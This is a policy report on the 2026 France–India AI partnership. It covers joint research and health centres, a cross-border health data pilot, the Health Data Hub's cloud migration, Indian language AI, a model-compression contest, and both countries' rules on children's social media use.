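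### What does the partnership itself add?

So far the partnership has added very little at any of these layers. The official texts don't provide for a shared model or a shared computing facility. The two countries have joint projects in research, health and language, which may produce useful applications. The closest thing to an AI deal between companies in Macron's speech was the hospital administration project in Bengaluru, but its Indian partner is a research institute.

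In August, Mistral listed its recent steps to expand sovereign AI. It mentioned Microsoft, the pooling scheme for European companies and a new partnership with HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, which Mistral (2026) describes as covering the wider Middle East. French and Indian firms may well have ordinary sales agreements that they did not announce. But both governments would surely have publicised a flagship deal, since it would have suited their joint Year of Innovation.

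France India AI Initiative's *Indo-French Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a white paper written by two foundations and endorsed by Macron's AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, proposes a "Sovereign Compute Access Pass" for sharing AI infrastructure. It also suggests an encrypted channel for driving and transport data, a shared collection of unusual traffic situations for training driverless cars, and support for chip development. It argues that the two countries could together become a "third pole" in AI for cars. This aim is narrower than the usual talk of a third way and more convincing for that reason, since both countries have large car industries and driverless cars could learn a lot from Indian traffic. Neither government has adopted these recommendations.

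Some observers see the partnership as a third force in AI. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand's *France’s AI Power Trio Macron, Mensch & LeCun Play the India Summit* presents Macron's visit as an attempt to position France and India between American dominance and China's state-led model, at a time when many Europeans have come to doubt the United States as an ally. It also reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in a speech in Delhi that the important question was who controls AI and who benefits from it. Devillier, a French professor of AI law, called the two leaders' joint appearance in Paris in 2025 a turning point in their countries' relations on technology.

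Sceptics tend to focus on industry rather than diplomacy. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argued in November that India had picked a few companies to support without creating the conditions for an industry around them. They thought it fair to ask why a subsidised company was selling Chinese models, but blamed the policy more than the company. Similar doubts apply to France, where nearly all the hopes rest on one developer.

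The two views are compatible. France and India can act as a third force in negotiations, where two large democracies on the same side have some influence even if their models are second-best. In the market, they are separate customers of the same American chipmaker, and each has a promising developer that has to resell Chinese models.

As a modest first step, Mistral and Sarvam could each offer the other's models to its own customers. This would be quite easy and wouldn't require a summit or a treaty, because both companies have published models that anyone can download and both now run platforms that host other companies' models. However, the outside suppliers that Business Standard listed for Sarvam's platform at its launch were all Chinese, and the first outside developer on Mistral's platform was also Chinese.

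## What are the joint centres for research and health doing?

Most of the partnership's joint institutions are in research and health. So far, only the startup programme at Station F has a clear record of completed activity. The AI health centre has opened, but its published programme is still only plans. The digital sciences centre has not visibly opened, although the two governments have announced it three times.

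| Project | Signed | Opened or started | Money and staff | Latest public sign of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI health centre | Letter of intent, September 2025; memorandum, early 2026 | 18 February 2026 | Not published | Plans for a 2027 summer school |
| Digital sciences centre | Letter of intent, February 2025; declaration of intent, February 2026 | No opening reported | Not published | Listed as an outcome in June 2026 |
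| Research call in AI and mathematics | Memorandum, January 2024 | Due in February or March 2026; opening not confirmed | Joint funding, amount not published | Advance notice, January 2026 |
| Bengaluru hospital administration project | Not published | Not published | Not published | Macron's speech, February 2026 |
| Health data pilot | Letter of intent, March 2026 | Announced 19 February 2026; no data transfer reported | No money in the letter | Named in the June 2026 roadmap |
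| Station F places | Agreement, February 2025 | May 2025 | Ten startups at a time; cost not published | Second group's pitches, 24 June 2026 |
| India–France Innovation Network | Not published | 17 February 2026 | Not published | Possible steering committee, June 2026 |

### The AI health centre in New Delhi

The Indo-French Centre for AI in Health took about a year and a half to set up. AIIMS and Sorbonne University began talks at a conference on AI and brain health in September 2024, according to Sorbonne University's *RUSH symposium, India 2026*. A year later they signed a letter of intent with the Paris Brain Institute. The university dates a memorandum with AIIMS to January 2026, but elsewhere it says a three-way memorandum was signed during Macron's trip in February, so there may be two.

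The Paris Brain Institute's *Inauguration of the Franco-Indian Center for AI* (2026) describes four parts of the centre's first programme, "One Brain Health". In one, researchers will use AI to combine several kinds of patient data and look for biomarkers, measurable signs that help doctors diagnose or predict a disease. Another aims to make brain scans cheaper with low-field MRI scanners, which have weaker magnets than ordinary ones. They cost less and are easier to install, but produce poorer images. AI can sharpen the images, though doctors have to make sure that it doesn't add or remove signs of disease. The other two parts are a summer school in New Delhi in 2027 and advice on public policy.

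There is a good scientific reason to collaborate, since a diagnostic model trained only on European patients may make more mistakes with Indian ones. The Paris institute cites the diversity of the two populations as an advantage. Macron had a broader aim at the inauguration, where NDTV reported that he called on the two countries to build "their own trusted AI systems" and rely less on technology from elsewhere. Cheaper scans could help many patients, but they would do little to reduce that reliance.

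The partners' announcements give no budget, headcount or director, though the Paris institute credits one of its scientists, Rahul Gaurav, with helping to lead the cooperation. The institute does publish figures for other work, and announced in November that it had won 15 grants totalling €5.5 million from the French research agency ANR.

In May the institute still described the summer school as a plan, along with a joint master's degree involving the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Delhi. By early December there was no public evidence that the centre had produced a study, clinical trial or tool, or done anything else beyond opening. Ten months is a short time in medical research, so this doesn't mean the centre is idle.

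### The digital sciences centre and the research calls

Official descriptions of the proposed centre of Inria and India's Department of Science and Technology have progressed more than the centre itself. After the declaration of intent in February, Inria announced the centre's "creation" on 20 February 2026, according to the French Institute in India's *Newsletter ENG March 2026* (2026). In June, the governments listed its "establishment".

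As of July, *India-France Cooperation in Science and Technology* (Embassy of India, Paris, 2026) listed only one step towards the centre in 2026, the February declaration "on establishing" it. None of these sources gives a location, director, budget or opening date. They also don't describe a research programme, so the centre's purpose is clear only in the broadest terms.

The same two institutions already support joint research without a centre. In 2025 they invited proposals in AI, cybersecurity and digital health, with a deadline of 16 October, according to CEFIPRA (2025). CEFIPRA, a Franco-Indian research fund in Delhi that dates from the 1980s, has supported more than 800 academic projects and led to over 4,000 publications, by the embassy's count. A new centre would need to offer something this fund can't, such as a permanent laboratory where French and Indian researchers work together.

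The call in AI and applied mathematics is a separate scheme. Under their 2024 memorandum, India's Department of Science and Technology (DST) and France's ANR chose two subjects, low-carbon hydrogen and mathematics for AI, and held the hydrogen call first. DST gave advance notice of the AI call on 29 January 2026 in its *Pre-announcement* (2026). Teams from both countries would apply together, from February or March until May, for funding from both agencies.

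The call was therefore almost due to open when Modi and Macron asked for its "early finalization" on 17 February. It is unclear whether it did open. In its July review, the embassy mentioned the memorandum and the two subjects but no open call, applications or winning projects. Even if the agencies kept to their timetable, they would have needed several months after May to choose the winners, so results would be unlikely before 2027.

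### The hospital project in Bengaluru

Macron also mentioned the St John's project on hospital administration in his speech. This is a sensible use for AI agents, since hospital staff spend a lot of time on forms, appointments and billing, and a mistake there is usually less dangerous than a wrong diagnosis.

The project does not appear in the February joint statement, the June list of outcomes or the embassy's July reviews, so the official record has no signing date, funding, staff or result for it. The project is easy to confuse with the health data pilot, which involves Narayana Health, a hospital group also headquartered in Bengaluru.

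### Startups at Station F

HEC Paris, a business school, runs the Station F programme with the campus. The first ten Indian startups took part in 2025. A second group of ten pitched at a demonstration day at Station F on 24 June 2026, according to India's Ministry of External Affairs. They work in health, climate, space and industrial AI, among other fields.

Modi and Macron announced places for "an additional 10" startups ten days before those pitches. The Indian side had probably chosen the second group by then, unless the leaders meant a third group. India's electronics and IT ministry had been discussing two more groups with the organisers.

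The programme gives Indian founders a base in Paris and access to European investors, a small but real benefit. The official brief doesn't cover what happened to the first ten companies afterwards, such as whether they found French customers, raised money or opened an office. It also describes only Indian companies going to France. The roadmap mentions an "InnoXchange Bridge" that could give startups from each country access to the other's laboratories and investors, but this is still only an idea.

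The figures for Bharat Innovates, the Indian startup event in Nice in June, are much larger. The ministry counted 120 startups and more than €220 million in funding commitments. The startups came from 13 sectors, so only part of that money would go to AI, and investors can still back out.

The India–France Innovation Network is meant to be more permanent. The leaders launched it in February as a digital network for innovators, startups, businesses and incubators. In later texts, they call it a "key achievement" of the Year of Innovation but do not say how many members it has or what those members have done through it.

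C-CAMP, a life sciences hub in Bengaluru, also has a partnership with PariSanté Campus, a digital health cluster in Paris. They signed a letter of intent in February 2025. BioVoice News' *C-CAMP and PariSanté Campus* reports that they chose to focus on digital health and "One Health", which treats human, animal and environmental health together. A year later the governments "reaffirmed" the partnership, but their accounts mention no joint product or company.

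### What would the health data pilot share?

The Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR) and the French Health Data Hub announced their pilot at the Delhi summit on 19 February. It would test DEPA, India's consent-based design, in medical research. The first proposed project would compare heart attacks in the two countries. The Indian data would come from Narayana Health and the French data from e-Must, a heart attack registry that the Paris region's health agency supports. Researchers would use AI to study risk factors and the care patients receive.

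Under this plan, Indian records would go to France and be "hosted securely within the Health Data Hub alongside French data", according to Health Data Hub's *France-India* (2026). *France-India* does not mention French records going to India. The heart attack project was only "under consideration" at the time.

The two institutions promised much less in ICMR's *Letter of Intent*, which they later signed. They agreed to exchange good practice and train people in managing health data, and added that pilot projects "could" complement this. The letter is not legally binding and commits no money. Each project would need its own funding and, where necessary, its own agreement.

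The letter is dated 12 March 2026, but the Indian embassy said it was signed during Modi's visit in June, when the governments presented it as a new outcome. The hub changed directors within six weeks of signing the letter, which is unlikely to have helped it start a new international project.

The partners have not explained in detail how consent would work. The roadmap calls the data sharing "consent-based", which fits India's approach better than France's. Under NRCeS's *National Digital Health Blueprint*, Indian health services should collect and use data with consent, but researchers may use anonymised data if they follow set principles. In France, a study of existing records normally doesn't require each patient's agreement. Researchers have to inform patients, who can generally object, and show that the project serves the public interest. A joint study might therefore need Indian patients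 to agree first, but would include French patients unless they objected.

The two main laws would be India's data protection act, which would govern Narayana's decision to share personal data, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which would cover whatever the hub does with it in France. Properly anonymised data would fall outside most of these rules, but detailed medical histories are hard to anonymise without losing the information that makes them useful.

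### How one research query might run

Suppose researchers want to know whether people in India have heart attacks at a younger age than people around Paris, and whether diabetes explains the difference. The partners have not published a protocol or reported running any query. Based on their plan and the usual French procedure, it might go like this:

1. The researchers list the data they need, such as age, sex, smoking, diabetes and the time between the first symptoms and treatment. They don't need names or addresses.
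2. They apply through the Health Data Hub. An expert committee called CESREES assesses the project's methods and public interest, and CNIL, the French data protection authority, decides whether to authorise it.
3. In India, an ethics committee reviews the study. Narayana selects patients who have consented, or prepares anonymised data, and removes everything the researchers didn't ask for.
4. Narayana sends an encrypted file to France, where the hub places it in a closed workspace with the matching data from e-Must.
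5. The researchers log in and compare the two groups. They can analyse individual records there but can't download them.
6. The hub checks the results before releasing them. A table of average ages could leave the workspace, but a line describing one 31-year-old patient from a small town could not.

The answer would still need careful interpretation, because the French registry covers heart attack patients treated by emergency medical teams, while the Indian data would come from a private hospital group. If older or poorer Indians are less likely to reach those hospitals, Indian patients could look younger or healthier than they are. AI can't correct for people missing from the data unless the researchers know something about them from another source.

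The two countries could also make the comparison without moving any records. In a federated system, researchers send the same program to both institutions, and each runs it on its own data and returns only totals or model updates. The France India AI Initiative recommends this approach for medical AI. PSL University's *AI India Impact Summit 2026* describes an agreement between French researchers, IIT Delhi and the Indian Institute of Science to develop such methods. Emmanuel Bacry, the Health Data Hub's chief scientist and a witness to the letter with ICMR, also works at PSL, so the two groups could easily share what they learn.

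A federated system would give India more control over its data. But hospitals record the same condition in different ways, and these differences are harder to find and fix when nobody can see both sets of records together.

India was still working out its own approach in the summer. On 6 and 7 July, ICMR's digital health institute held a workshop to collect recommendations on data sharing. iSPIRT, an Indian technology think tank that promotes DEPA, told the workshop that DEPA should be a foundation for training medical AI. The Indian embassy lists iSPIRT as a supporter of the French pilot, but the French hub names the Inria Foundation instead. There is no public report of Indian patient data reaching France.

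### Who hosts the Health Data Hub?

If Narayana had sent its records to the hub in February, they would probably have been stored on Microsoft servers. The French government chose the company's Azure cloud in 2019 without a competitive tender, according to Marchandon of Reuters. The hub was supposed to hold a copy of the national health database, which includes insurance claims for almost everyone in France. CNIL refused to approve a permanent transfer of the full database because US law might give American authorities access to it.

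Defenders of the choice reasonably pointed out that the hub needed a cloud that could handle very large datasets securely, and that it had designed its system from the start so that it could change hosts. The hub also maintains that French and European services have only recently become good enough. Critics answered that no technical protection removes the legal problem, and the Microsoft executive's testimony to the French Senate in 2025 strongly supported their view.

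The sovereignty dispute embarrassed the government and also slowed the research work that the hub was created to do. The hub couldn't supply the data by itself because it didn't have its own copy of the main database. It expects access to become much faster once it has one.

The government wanted to leave Azure by the end of 2022 but missed that date, according to ActuIA's *AI and Health Data*. In July 2025 it began looking for a new host for the copy of the national database. The hub then studied whether it could move its whole platform sooner. On 23 April 2026 it chose Scaleway, a subsidiary of the French telecoms group Iliad, after a two-and-a-half-month selection process with more than 350 technical requirements. Health Data Hub's *La Plateforme des données de santé engage sa migration* (2026) acknowledges that each bidder's offer covered only part of what the hub needed. The hub will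 therefore have to develop some security features with Scaleway.

When Scaleway won the contract, it was still working towards SecNumCloud, the French state's strictest cloud certification, which requires protection against access under non-European law. According to Mobile Europe's *Scaleway to replace Microsoft in hosting French Health Data Hub*, the hub seems to have given more weight to technical criteria than to whether a bidder already held the certificate. A French owner already removes much of the American legal risk, but the certificate would provide independent evidence that the service meets the full standard.

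The hub planned to leave Azure gradually during 2026 and to have its copy of the main database on Scaleway between the end of that year and early 2027. In December 2026 that period had only just begun, so some of the hub's work may still have been running on Microsoft's servers.

French hospitals have a similar problem with their own data warehouses, which are separate from the hub and on which the state has spent €75 million. *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux* (Boero, 2026) reports that on 26 November the Court of Auditors, which examines public spending, acknowledged progress but found the work on sovereignty incomplete.

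Moving to Scaleway makes the French claim to sovereignty over health data much more credible. It does less for India, because the records of Narayana's patients would leave an American company's cloud but still be abroad, with a French company and under European law. If India applied the standard France applied to Microsoft, it would keep the records at home and let the French researchers send their analysis to India.

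## What became of the language and energy projects?

Macron's speech also covered projects to make AI work in more languages and use less energy. By December 2026, the clearest result was in energy, where a contest to shrink AI models had ended in July with winners from India, China and France. The main result on languages was a promising prototype.

### A device that works offline

Current AI, which Macron said France and India had "jointly launched", is a partnership that develops AI in the public interest. Governments, foundations and companies, including Google and Salesforce, set it up at the AI Action Summit in Paris with $400 million in pledges, and it hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. India was one of several governments that supported it, so "jointly launched" somewhat overstates India's role. Holzbauer (2026) counts 61 member states, probably by confusing Current AI's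 members with the countries that signed the Paris summit's statement.

Current AI showed its translation tool in New Delhi on 20 February, the day after the speech. The small black device has a microphone, a camera and a screen, according to a report carried by Sarkari Forms. Macron called it a tool for translation, but its first application is an assistant for people with poor eyesight. The user presses a button and asks a question about their surroundings. Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026) records how the engineers explained the next steps:

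1. A speech recognition model turns the question into text.
2. A translation model puts the text into English.
3. A language model uses a photo from the camera to answer in English.
4. The translation model puts the answer into the user's language.
5. A speech model reads it aloud.

All of this happens on the device, so it needs no internet connection and the user's questions stay private. The speech and translation models come from Bhashini, the Indian government's language service, and cover at least 22 languages. To fit them on the device, Bhashini's engineers stored the models' numbers less precisely, a technique called quantization. They said this did not reduce the models' accuracy, but they gave no figures.

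In the demonstration, the device correctly named three brands of chocolate bar on a table when asked in English. The presenters asked other questions in Hindi.

A mistake at any step carries through to the next, and translating through English adds its own risks. In Bengali, for example, people "eat" water as well as food. A translation model has to recognise such differences twice, once when translating into English and again when translating out of it.

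The team built the prototype in about six weeks, on a processor from the American company Nvidia. The team's lead engineer said the software could run on other hardware. Current AI and Bhashini invited developers to build on the design through a new contest, for which Bhashini promised $110,000. The February accounts describe a stage demonstration and don't mention any regular users.

### Why are some languages harder for AI?

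Bhashini reaches far more people than the device. Modi launched it in July 2022, with a budget of about 5 billion rupees over three years, according to Swarajya. Government bodies and companies can use it to add translation and speech to their services. India's Press Information Bureau says it is also meant to help people who struggle with reading, typing or complicated menus.

By July 2025 Bhashini handled 36 languages in text and 24 in speech, and its models had run more than 3 billion times. Nag told Republic World (2025) that this meant "three billion times, language was not a barrier". That overstates it, because one spoken question can take several runs. The device in Delhi uses Bhashini's models four times for each question. Even so, use was heavy by February 2026, when the service handled 15 million runs a day on 200 GPUs.

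AI models learn a language from plain text and other kinds of examples. A translation model needs the same sentences in two languages, and a speech recognition model needs recordings with accurate transcripts. English has plenty of all of these, but many Indian languages have very little.

More than 10 million people speak Bhili, for example, mainly in western and central India, but it has no script of its own and little written material. Bhashini's staff couldn't find enough Bhili text on the internet, so they worked with translators to create it. Bhili is still difficult for a model to learn because its spelling isn't settled, and the same word can appear in several forms.

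Translated data can also miss local knowledge. A speaker at the Delhi session described a young woman in Jharkhand who was labelling pictures for an AI system. She recognised an insect as good for the plants, though the standard label would have been "pest".

Many models use more tokens for a sentence in an Indian script than for the same sentence in English. Processing more tokens takes more computing and electricity, so a model that suits the language can also save energy.

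Results are already fairly good for some of the biggest languages. Chourasia's *Sarvam-30B*, which documents a compressed version of an Indian model, includes tests on professionally translated exam questions. The original model answered 84 percent correctly in Hindi, 76 percent in Telugu and 70 percent in Bengali. With only about 100 questions per language, each score could easily be off by seven to nine points. The tests also used written questions, so they don't measure how well a model understands a farmer speaking on a bad phone line. All three languages have tens of millions of speakers and a large written literature, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model would handle Bhili.

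Chandrashekar and Maya K point out that the live translation of Modi's speech at the AI Impact Summit didn't cover all 22 of India's officially listed languages. They want the government to make support for local languages a standard when it buys AI, and to build a free national collection of language data. The purchasing standard could do more than another prototype because it would give companies a reason to support languages that aren't profitable.

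### A coalition without obligations

France, the UN Environment Programme and the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) run the Coalition for Sustainable AI. It began at the Paris summit with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries, according to the French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). Anne Le Hénanff, the French AI minister, said in Delhi a year later that it had more than 220. India has supported it from the start.

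Companies, associations and research institutes can join the Sustainable AI Coalition as members, while governments and international organisations can join as supporters. All of them endorse a shared vision. The coalition's *Coalition for Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* describes it as "not binding", and membership is free.

The coalition also launched without some of the companies that matter most. Data Center Dynamics reported at the time that Nvidia, AMD, IBM and Mistral had joined, but OpenAI, Anthropic and the largest cloud companies had not. The coalition has since grown from 91 partners to 220, but that doesn't mean anyone is using less electricity. It can still be useful as a place to agree on how to measure AI's energy use. In February it published the second version of a guide to environmental standards for AI, together with the ITU and other standards bodies.

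### The contest to shrink AI models

The international challenge that Macron announced with India and UNESCO became the Resilient AI Challenge. Teams compressed an existing open model so that it used less energy. Anyone of legal age could enter for free, but entrants had to publish their compressed models for others to use.

The Sustainable AI Coalition's *FAQ SHEET* explains the scoring. Each model first had to pass an 80 percent quality threshold, presumably compared with the original. The judges then ranked the passing models by the total energy each used to complete the same tests on the same type of chip. They didn't adjust for the length of the answers, so models that gave longer answers were at a disadvantage. The tests were secret and included some in Indian languages. PEReN, a French government centre for digital expertise, led the evaluation.

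Winners got publicity, coaching, computing time on an Indian government platform and access to the companies behind the models. The organisers listed no cash prize. They announced the winners in Geneva on 8 July, according to the Sustainable AI Coalition's *Resilient AI Challenge*.

| Task | Original model | Winning team |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | Voxtral Realtime, from Mistral | Military College of Telecommunication Engineering, India |
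| Image to text | Gemma 4, from Google | Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with Beijing Forestry University |
| Text to text | Sarvam-30B, from Sarvam | Wavestone, a French consultancy |

Indian and French teams thus each improved a model from the other country. This is closer to joint work on AI models than anything in the official agreements. The Chinese win also shows the advantage of an open contest, though it is awkward given the talk of independence from China.

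The winners' achievements are harder to assess. The organisers' page gives neither the number of entrants nor the winners' energy scores. Wavestone (2026) says its team cut "resource consumption" by 45 percent while maintaining performance, but doesn't specify whether the resource was energy.

Chourasia's entry, which is not among the named winners, shrinks Sarvam-30B from about 64 to 17 gigabytes by storing most of its parameters in 4 bits each instead of 16. The chip uses much of its energy moving parameters out of memory, so storing them in fewer bits saves energy. In Chourasia's own tests, the compressed model used about 41 percent as much energy as the original and kept about 97 percent of its quality on average. Accuracy fell from 84 to 79 percent in Hindi but barely changed in Bengali, though the samples were so small that either result could be chance.

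The contest's rules allowed quality to fall much further than that. The Sustainable AI Coalition's *TERMS RESILIENT AI CHALLENGE* also warns that the judges didn't assess safety or harmful outputs, and that a win doesn't make a model ready for real use. A hospital would need to test these models itself before using one.

### Does "frugal" AI use less electricity?

"Frugal AI" is a popular phrase in both countries. The most useful way to measure how frugal a model is is by the energy it needs to complete a task to a given standard. The AI Energy Score, which the French government listed among the results of the Paris summit, compares the energy performance of more than 200 models.

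Chatbot energy use is usually measured per query. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for two minutes. Two months later, Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for a typical text query to its Gemini assistant. Both figures come from the companies themselves and are already rather old. An AI agent that works on a task for hours can use far more energy.

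Low energy per query doesn't guarantee low energy use overall. Leaving training aside, the total is simply:

total energy = number of queries × energy per query

If compression cuts the energy per query by 45 percent, total energy use falls only if the number of queries grows by less than about 82 percent. With Chourasia's larger saving, the number of queries could grow to about 2.4 times its old level before the benefit disappeared. Cheaper AI attracts more users, which economists call a rebound effect.

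The Indian government wants much of this growth. At the challenge's launch, Abhishek Singh of India's IT ministry said that India was "not chasing the trillion parameter models". He explained that the cost of each query matters when the state pays for a service that hundreds of millions of people may use, according to Digital Watch's *Smaller Footprint Bigger Impact Building Sustainable AI for the Future* (2026). This is a good argument for small models, but mainly because they let more people use AI, so if the policy works, India could easily use more electricity for AI.

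Smaller models would still use less energy than large ones doing the same work, and starting from an existing model saves the energy needed to train a new one. At the same event, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that open models save energy because companies don't all have to repeat the same training. But neither government has proposed a limit on AI's total electricity use. France is promoting efficient models while developers seek 28.6 gigawatts for new data centres there, and the coalition's rules don't prevent its members from building them.

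### What did India and France promise Africa?

In Delhi, Macron promised to put AI on the agenda of Africa Forward, the summit planned for Nairobi on 11 and 12 May 2026. He argued that Africa's young and growing population deserved the best digital tools.

India's promise was vaguer. In the February joint statement, published on PMIndia, Modi reaffirmed support in five areas: AI, energy, health, agriculture and the ocean economy. The statement offered African countries no money, computing capacity or AI project.

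Expectations had been higher. France's development agency held a meeting in January to prepare a dialogue between India, Africa and France. Holzbauer, citing French presidential sources, reported that the Delhi summit might produce a fund for African startups working on responsible AI. Holzbauer also wrote that India and France intended to make computing capacity easier to get.

The AI commitments that Modi and Macron adopted in Nice, a month after the Nairobi summit, don't include a joint project for Africa. The closest is their hope of offering countries in the Global South a design for sharing health data. A separate India–France scheme for developing countries in the Indo-Pacific may be more practical. By February the two governments had chosen joint projects in health, digital startups and digital public infrastructure, but the joint statement doesn't name the projects or the countries.

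Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said in Delhi that about 95 percent of the country's energy mix was renewable, which makes it an attractive place to run AI. He also thought countries should be realistic about sovereignty and choose which parts of AI to build themselves and which to get through cooperation. A cheap device that works offline could be one of those parts, but the version in Delhi was built around Indian languages, so someone would first have to add good models for Swahili and Kenya's smaller languages.

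## Did India join France on protecting children online?

India had not joined France on protecting children online by early December 2026. It had set no minimum age for social media. France had no ban in force either, because its Constitutional Council struck one down in August. The two governments did agree in June to work on making AI services safer for children, but that is separate from setting a minimum age for social media.

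### What had India agreed to in February?

In Delhi, Macron presented Indian support as settled. He told Modi "you will join this club", then said it was great news "that India will join such an approach", according to Digital Watch's transcript. He named Greece and Spain as fellow members.

Nothing in the bilateral texts shows that India joined France on protecting children online. The February joint statement, issued two days before the speech, doesn't mention children's safety online. Modi spoke next and did not take up the invitation.

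Macron seems to have presented a measure India was considering as one it would adopt. He had some grounds for optimism. India had begun talks with social media companies about a blanket age-based restriction, according to Policy Circle's *India's social media ban debate is really about enforcement*. A member of parliament had also proposed a bill to disable the accounts of under-16s, though bills from individual members almost never become law in India.

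### The French ban and who would have enforced it

The French bill followed a parliamentary inquiry into TikTok, which reported in September 2025 that the app drew children into a form of addiction. The Conseil d'État, which advises on draft laws, noted in its opinion that the original bill combined a ban for under-15s with a "digital curfew" for older teenagers.

The National Assembly passed its version in January 2026. The Senate wanted stricter rules for some platforms than for others, but on 20 July negotiators from both chambers settled on a ban that covered them all, according to Mouly (2026), in *Réseaux sociaux*. The Assembly gave its final approval the next day.

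The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à protéger les mineurs* (2026) barred under-15s from social networks in a provision only a few lines long. It exempted online encyclopaedias, educational and scientific directories, and platforms for free software or open-source educational projects. The ban would have applied to new accounts from 1 September and to existing ones four months later.

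The final text didn't specify who had to check ages. Parliament had removed a clause on age verification, according to PPC Land's *France bans under 15s from social media but cuts age verification clause*. EU law probably explains the omission. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission supervises the largest platforms, and member states have little room to add their own duties. In January, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that France could set a "digital age" that platforms had to respect, but that the EU would enforce it, according to New Vision's *France has right to ban social media for under-15s, EU says* (2026).

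The Commission was satisfied with this division of labour at first. On 6 July, however, it objected that the bill would encroach on the DSA, according to Satellifacts' *Réseaux sociaux* (2026).

### Why the Constitutional Council struck it down

Two groups of left-wing deputies challenged the ban. La France Insoumise argued in its referral, LFI (2026), that access to online services is part of free expression. The Socialists objected to the means, but wrote in their referral, PS (2026), that they fully shared the aim of protecting children and that features such as endless scrolling were harmful.

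The Council ruled on 14 August. In Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2026-911 DC* (2026), it accepted that the risks of addiction, isolation, harassment, fraud and pornography could justify limits on children's access. But it found three faults in this law:

- The ban covered nearly every site where users connect and share content, whether or not anyone had shown it to be dangerous. It could have caught messaging apps, multiplayer games and networks that schools use for activities.
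- Parents had no power to lift the ban or allow particular services, and the law ignored differences in children's maturity.
- In practice, everyone would have had to prove their age, adults included, but the law set no conditions or limits for these checks.

The last fault was awkward for France. Its parliament had kept age checks out of the law, probably to avoid a conflict with the EU, and then lost in Paris partly because of that omission.

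An EU-wide ban could solve this, because the EU can write the rules for age checks. Macron asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen for one in a letter of 29 August. He did not explain how the ban would handle age verification, according to The Next Web's *Macron asks Brussels for an under-15s social media ban*.

The rest of the French law was promulgated on 24 August, according to OpenCongress France's *Protéger les mineurs des risques auxquels les expose l'utilisation des réseaux sociaux* (2026). It mainly extends the ban on mobile phones in primary and lower secondary schools to upper secondary schools.

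### The second French attempt

In mid-September France sent the Commission a new draft. It no longer targets whole platforms, but features that the government considers harmful or addictive, according to Yaktu's *La France relance son projet d'interdiction des réseaux sociaux* (2026). Euractiv's *La France opte pour des restrictions moins strictes sur les réseaux sociaux* (2026) reported that teenagers aged 13 to 15 could use social networks with a parent's permission. These changes answer the Council's first two objections fairly directly.

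Macron wants parliament to adopt the new text by spring 2027, according to Telecompaper's *French court blocks social media ban for under-15s*. His term ends in May 2027. Former prime minister Gabriel Attal has called for a referendum instead.

The Commission may not let France move that fast. Von der Leyen said in July that children should have "phased and gradual access to social media" and promised an EU proposal, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In October the Commission asked Austria to wait at least a year before banning social media for under-14s. *Réseaux sociaux interdits aux mineurs* (Loupia, 2026) explained that the Commission takes the same position on all national plans that compete with its own, and may apply it to the French plan too. A delay of that length would extend beyond the end of Macron's presidency.

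### What are India's rules?

India already has a law that is stricter than the French ban in one respect. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 counts everyone under 18 as a child and requires companies to get "verifiable" consent from a parent before they process a child's data. A social network can't run an account without processing data, so under-18s may need a parent's permission to join, as Chambers noted when the rules were still a draft. The government issued the final rules in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months, until May 2027, to comply.

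The rule has two gaps. A company can check that the person giving consent is an adult, but checking that they are the child's parent is much harder. And a 13-year-old who claims to be 18 may never see the request for consent.

Whether India would go further and set a minimum age was unclear for most of 2026:

- In March the government was considering a separate law with graded limits for different ages, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *Regulating Social Media Use by Children* (2026).
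- In July Modi told the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, that Australia's efforts were "inspiring the world". India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, said the government was discussing limits for under-16s but had made no final decision, according to Prokerala's *Centre in talks with stakeholders on social media curbs for kids* (2026).
- In August an IT ministry consultation with civil society groups concluded that a blanket ban wouldn't be effective, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY consultation says blanket social media ban for children won't be effective* (2026).
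- In October the government said it had no current plan to ban social media for under-18s, according to Tamil Murasu's *சிறார்களுக்கு சமூக ஊடகத் தடை இல்லை* (2026).
- In late November Siraj Daily's *സാമൂഹിക മാധ്യമ നിയന്ത്രണം* (2026) reported that India would not set an age limit for teenagers and would rely on self-regulation.

The Supreme Court has pushed the other way. On 28 September it heard a case brought by a charity, Just Rights for Children Alliance. According to Hindustan Times' *'How can 12-13 year-olds have social media accounts?'* (2026), the judges told the government to fix the law on minors' accounts or face a direction from the court. Mohanty's *SC asks Centre to examine statutory safeguards for minors using social media* (2026) reported a milder request to consider adding safeguards to the existing rules for online platforms. In both accounts, the court left the choice of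 remedy to the government.

The next step will probably come from the National Commission for Protection of Child Rights, a government body. In early December, one of its officials said that VPNs, which hide a user's location, complicate bans, and favoured "co-regulation". This usually means that the state sets the aims and companies help write the detailed rules. The commission has consulted Meta, Google, Snapchat and the Indian company ShareChat, and expected to publish draft guidelines that month, according to Hindustan Times' *VPNs complicate social media bans for children, favour 'co-regulation' framework* (2026).

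Some Indian states have been keener on bans. Goa and Andhra Pradesh were studying age limits in January 2026, and in March the chief minister of Karnataka announced a ban for under-16s. A state probably could not enforce one alone, since the constitution gives the central government power over communications.

The new French draft is closer to India's data protection law than to the ban Macron invited Modi to support. Both the draft and the Indian law would let younger teenagers use social media if a parent agrees. France made this change because of its own constitution, not because of anything India did.

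### Can a website check a user's age without learning their name?

It can, if someone else confirms the age. The EU's age-verification app, whose design the Commission published in July 2025, works this way. France was among the first countries to test it. Suppose a 16-year-old in Lyon wants to join a network with a minimum age of 15:

1. The teenager installs the app and proves their age once, for example with a passport or through a public service that already has their date of birth.
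2. The organisation that checked the age sends the phone a batch of digitally signed proofs. Each one confirms that the holder is over 15 and nothing else.
3. The network asks for proof of age. The teenager approves, and the app sends one of the proofs.
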